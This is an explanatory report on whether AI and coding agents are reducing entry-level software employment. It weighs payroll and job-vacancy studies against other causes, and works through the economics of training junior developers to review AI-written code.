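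### What the payroll data show

The figures come from ADP, which handles payroll for over 26 million workers at American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tracked 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month at firms that used ADP continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how easily language models could automate their tasks. Software developers are in the most exposed group, along with accountants and customer service staff.

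Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. The shortfall is therefore

1 − 0.89/1.10 ≈ 19 percent

Employment of young people in occupations exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment of other people their age. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

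This 19 percent covers all exposed occupations, whereas the 20 percent fall that Brynjolfsson and colleagues presented in January 2026 covers only young developers. In July, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* still showed a large decline among the youngest developers, modest declines in the next-youngest groups and growth among older ones.

The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because young workers in exposed occupations left their jobs more often than before. Suppose a firm hires ten 22-year-olds a year and has 40 engineers aged 22 to 25. If it cuts hiring to seven a year, it will have 31 engineers in that age group after three years, over a fifth fewer, without dismissing anyone. Its older engineers joined before the cut, so their number doesn't change at first.

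AI as Normal Technology suggests why firms adjust this way. A firm that dismissed experienced staff would have to pay severance and would lose knowledge it needs to use AI well, and normal turnover shrinks the workforce within a few years anyway.

Base pay followed similar trends in more and less exposed occupations, but for part of the period it rose somewhat faster for developers aged 22 to 25 than for older developers. Firms may have cut hiring most for their lowest-paid jobs, which would raise average pay. Or fewer young people may have wanted these jobs, in which case employers' decisions would explain less of the fall in employment.

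### How much of the fall AI explains

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the whole gap. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, finds the timing surprising because AI models could do so little in 2022. It cites two papers in which hiring in AI-exposed occupations began to fall after interest rates rose in March 2022 but before ChatGPT's release.

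The economists reply that exposed occupations are, on average, less sensitive to interest rates than others such as construction. Adjusting for this sensitivity leaves the gap between the most and least exposed groups at about 18 percentage points. However, they measured sensitivity with pre-2020 data that mainly capture effects on goods-producing industries, so the adjustment could easily miss how higher rates affected software companies.

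Another objection is that technology firms hired too many people during the pandemic. The gap barely changes when the economists leave out computer occupations and is only slightly smaller when they leave out technology firms. Over-hiring in technology therefore can't explain the gap in other occupations, but it could explain much of the fall among developers. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), the same economists attribute that fall to several causes.

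Exposed occupations in general also grew unusually fast early in the pandemic. Among young workers, employment in the most exposed group rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, then fell about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the earlier rise. The other 17 are harder to explain as a return to normal, which should have ended in late 2022.

The gap is much smaller in some stricter comparisons. The figures in this table cover workers aged 22 to 25 in all exposed occupations.

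| Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|
| Two most exposed groups against the other three | 19% |
| Most exposed group against the least exposed | 18 points |
| The same, adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation | 9 points |
| Most exposed against least exposed within the same firm | About 7% |
| Most exposed against least exposed in a national survey, 2022 to 2024 | 2 points |

It is unclear whether the estimate of AI's effect should be adjusted for education. If something else hurt graduates' job prospects, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller, adjusted figure is more accurate. But language models are good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, so the adjustment may also remove part of AI's effect.

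The comparison within firms removes factors that affect all of a firm's staff equally, such as a fall in sales. Earlier versions of the study put this estimate at 13 percent, then 16 percent. In February 2026, the economists reported that it became statistically significant only in 2024, and that other causes probably explained at least some of the earlier decline. By August they had improved how they match jobs to occupations, and the estimate had shrunk. Under the original study's sample rules, it is now about 5 percent and no longer statistically significant. The second most exposed group still shows a significant fall of about 11 percent.

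The gap in the national survey, the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, is 2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, whereas the payroll data show 13 points for about the same period. But the two sources nearly agree on professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 21 and 23 points. Many software developers work in these industries, so the disagreement matters less for conclusions about developers. The payroll sample also contains few very small firms, so some of the missing beginners may have found work at startups, although research the economists cite suggests that startups built around AI employ relatively senior people.

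Remote work is another possible cause, because it can slow learning on the job and so make beginners less valuable to employers. Lambert and Schindler, using online profiles and job advertisements, found that AI exposure predicts much less of the change in employment once they account for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method to their payroll data and found that AI exposure still mattered and remote work didn't. They attribute the discrepancy to differences between the datasets.

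Coding agents can't have caused most of the gap, which had already reached 15 percent by July 2025, only a few months after synchronous agents appeared. By June 2026 it was 19 percent. It grew by an average of almost half a point a month before July 2025 and just over a third of a point a month afterwards, so it did not widen faster as agents spread, at least across exposed occupations as a whole. But firms may take a year or more to change their hiring plans, so much of the agents' effect could still be missing from the data.

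One finding suggests that coding agents could make things worse for beginners. The economists used data on how people use Claude to separate occupations where people mostly hand over whole tasks from those where they mostly work with the model. Employment of young workers fell where people handed over tasks, but showed no clear pattern where they worked with the model. Coding agents lead programmers to hand over more whole tasks.

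Between a third and a half of the gap remains after adjusting for firms and education. AI probably contributed to the fall among young developers, but these figures don't show how much because they cover many occupations.

### What employers ask of beginners

In *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work*, Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026) used a database of nearly all online job vacancies in the United States to compare advertisements for developers with up to three years of experience and advertisements for those with four or more. In the year after ChatGPT's release, the number of junior advertisements fell by 14 to 15 percent relative to the number of senior ones. The relative fall was smaller in related technical occupations, and there was none in mechanical engineering, where AI can do less of the work.

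A relative fall of this size doesn't require many jobs to disappear. Suppose there are 100 junior and 100 senior vacancies, and employers rewrite eight of the junior advertisements to ask for four years of experience. The total stays the same, but there are now 92 junior and 108 senior vacancies, so the ratio of junior to senior vacancies has fallen by 15 percent. Westby and colleagues found that this kind of rewriting was common, and that experience requirements rose mainly because employers asked for more experience under the same job titles.

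The remaining junior advertisements put more emphasis on problem solving, communication and attention to detail. Demand did not shift towards specialized AI skills. People need the same general abilities to check an agent's work, but employers were already asking for them before agents existed, so review can't be why they started asking.

The timing raises the same doubt as in the payroll study. Job advertisements changed almost immediately after November 2022, when few firms could have reorganised their work around ChatGPT. Some employers may have acted on what they expected AI to do. Others may have become choosier because many experienced engineers were looking for work after the layoffs of that period. The comparison with mechanical engineering doesn't rule out this second explanation, since mechanical engineers had not had the same hiring boom.

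Beginners still seem to have trouble finding work. *AI Really Is Eviscerating Entry-Level Jobs, New Data Shows* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a sharp fall in entry-level vacancies for computer science graduates in New York City.

### Why agents take beginners' tasks first

Westby and colleagues argue that junior developers tend to get narrow, routine tasks that are easy to review. Senior developers spend more of their time on system design, review and coordination. Because a team can describe the junior tasks clearly and check them quickly, they also take little effort to hand to an agent.

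Fixing the double delivery fee on the shop's checkout page would once have been a good first task for a new engineer. While looking for the fault, she might have discovered that the refund page relies on the same fee, and remembered this a year later when a colleague proposed a change to refunds. If an agent fixes the bug in ten minutes, the shop gets the same correction, but no engineer learns that refunds depend on the fee.

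The payroll study has some evidence that experience of this kind has kept its value. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had a language model score occupations on how much they rely on codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, and on tacit knowledge, which comes from practice and mentoring. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations that rely more on codified knowledge, while employment of older workers grew faster in those that rely more on tacit knowledge. Only the result for older workers remains statistically significant after adjusting for education.

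### Who pays to train reviewers

Catalini, Hui and Wu argue that if agents take over beginners' tasks, firms will train too few people who can verify AI's work. Beginners used to do useful routine work that covered much of the cost of training them. Once agents do that work, a firm has to pay for the training itself, and another firm may hire the person as soon as she is trained.

Suppose a beginner costs a company $120,000 a year in pay and supervision, and does work that would otherwise cost $100,000. A year of training then costs the company $20,000. If agents can do the same work for $20,000, the year of training costs $100,000. If a trained engineer is worth $50,000 a year more to the company than it pays her, she has to stay for two years after her training for the company to recover that cost, compared with about five months without agents. If a competitor offers her the extra $50,000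 as pay, the company has to match the offer or lose her, and either way it never recovers the cost.

These figures are invented and based on the assumption that the beginner replaces the agent. A beginner who supervises agents well may produce much more than the agents would alone, which would lower the cost of training her. Either way, employers can still lose trained staff to competitors.

A single firm can hire only experienced people, but this doesn't work if every firm does it. The relative fall in junior vacancies was concentrated among larger firms, which can probably best afford to train people.

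A shortage of reviewers would develop slowly. Suppose an industry hires 100 beginners a year, each needs five years to become a fully capable reviewer, and each then reviews for 20 years. The table shows what happens if hiring permanently falls by 20 percent.

| Years after the cut | People in training | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 2,000 |
| 5 | 400 | 2,000 |
| 10 | 400 | 1,900 |
| 15 | 400 | 1,800 |
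| 25 | 400 | 1,600 |

The number of reviewers doesn't change for the first five years, so firms get no warning. After ten years it is 5 percent lower. Such a small loss would matter mainly if the need for human review had grown in the meantime, as it has so far. In Chen and Stratton's study, labour spent on review rose by 43 percent after firms adopted agents.

The supply could also fall for reasons outside firms' control. Westby and colleagues warn that graduates who can't find a first job may earn less for years, and some will presumably move to other careers. If students see this and choose other subjects, firms that want to hire beginners again may find fewer of them.

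### Whether beginners can learn by checking

The argument that there will be too few reviewers assumes that people learn to review mainly by writing code. The older Microsoft data suggest that people also learn by reviewing, since reviewers' comments became more useful as they got to know the code. But those reviewers were working developers who also wrote code, so the data don't show that people would learn as quickly without writing it.

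AI reviews could weaken the practice that beginners get from reviewing code. In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, developers who started from an AI review mostly looked at the lines it had commented on. A beginner who always sees the AI's comments first may get good at judging them without learning to find problems herself. She would avoid this by reviewing the code first, as Tufano and colleagues recommend, and could then use the AI's comments to see what she had missed.

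Firms could also build exercises from their own past code changes. The shop could give a new engineer 50 old changes, 25 of which contained bugs that somebody later fixed, and ask her to find the bugs. At 25 minutes per change, this would take about 21 hours and cost $1,250 at $60 an hour. She would learn about the shop's code and its typical mistakes, and the shop would find out how far it can rely on her reviews. She would still miss some of what engineers learn by investigating unsolved problems.

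### What cheaper machine review would change

Better machine review could make it safer for beginners to ship code. Suppose 30 percent of a beginner's changes to a page used only by the shop's staff contain a defect, and each defect costs $200. At the catch rates from CRBugBench, a colleague's review costs $30 in time and leaves an expected loss of $30 per change from missed defects. A machine review costs $3 and leaves an expected loss of about $17, so the beginner could release these changes without waiting for a colleague. On the payment page, where a defect costs $5,000, the shop would still want an experienced colleague to review the changes too.

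Machine review would also free up time for the engineers who supervise beginners. A senior engineer who spends 44 hours a month approving four junior colleagues' changes would need only about nine if machines handled four out of five changes. She could use some of the time saved to explain the difficult cases, which would probably help her colleagues more than another quick approval.

However, a machine reviewer also makes an agent's changes safer, and the agent costs less than the beginner. Cheaper review is therefore a reason to hire her only if she does something the agent doesn't, such as asking the warehouse staff what they need, or if the shop expects to need her judgement later.

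If machine review improves enough, it could remove much of the later need for human reviewers. The share of bugs that the best agents caught on CRBugBench rose by half in five months, while a person may need years to become a good reviewer. Someone who starts now could finish her training after machines have taken over most of the search for bugs. Her knowledge of the business would still help her decide which changes to make.

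Firms can't count on this yet, because review agents catch far fewer bugs in private code. If progress on private code stalls, a firm that stopped hiring beginners in 2023 can't quickly make up for the missing years. Hiring a few beginners now reduces that risk, but a firm that pays to train them as reviewers may lose them to competitors that trained none.
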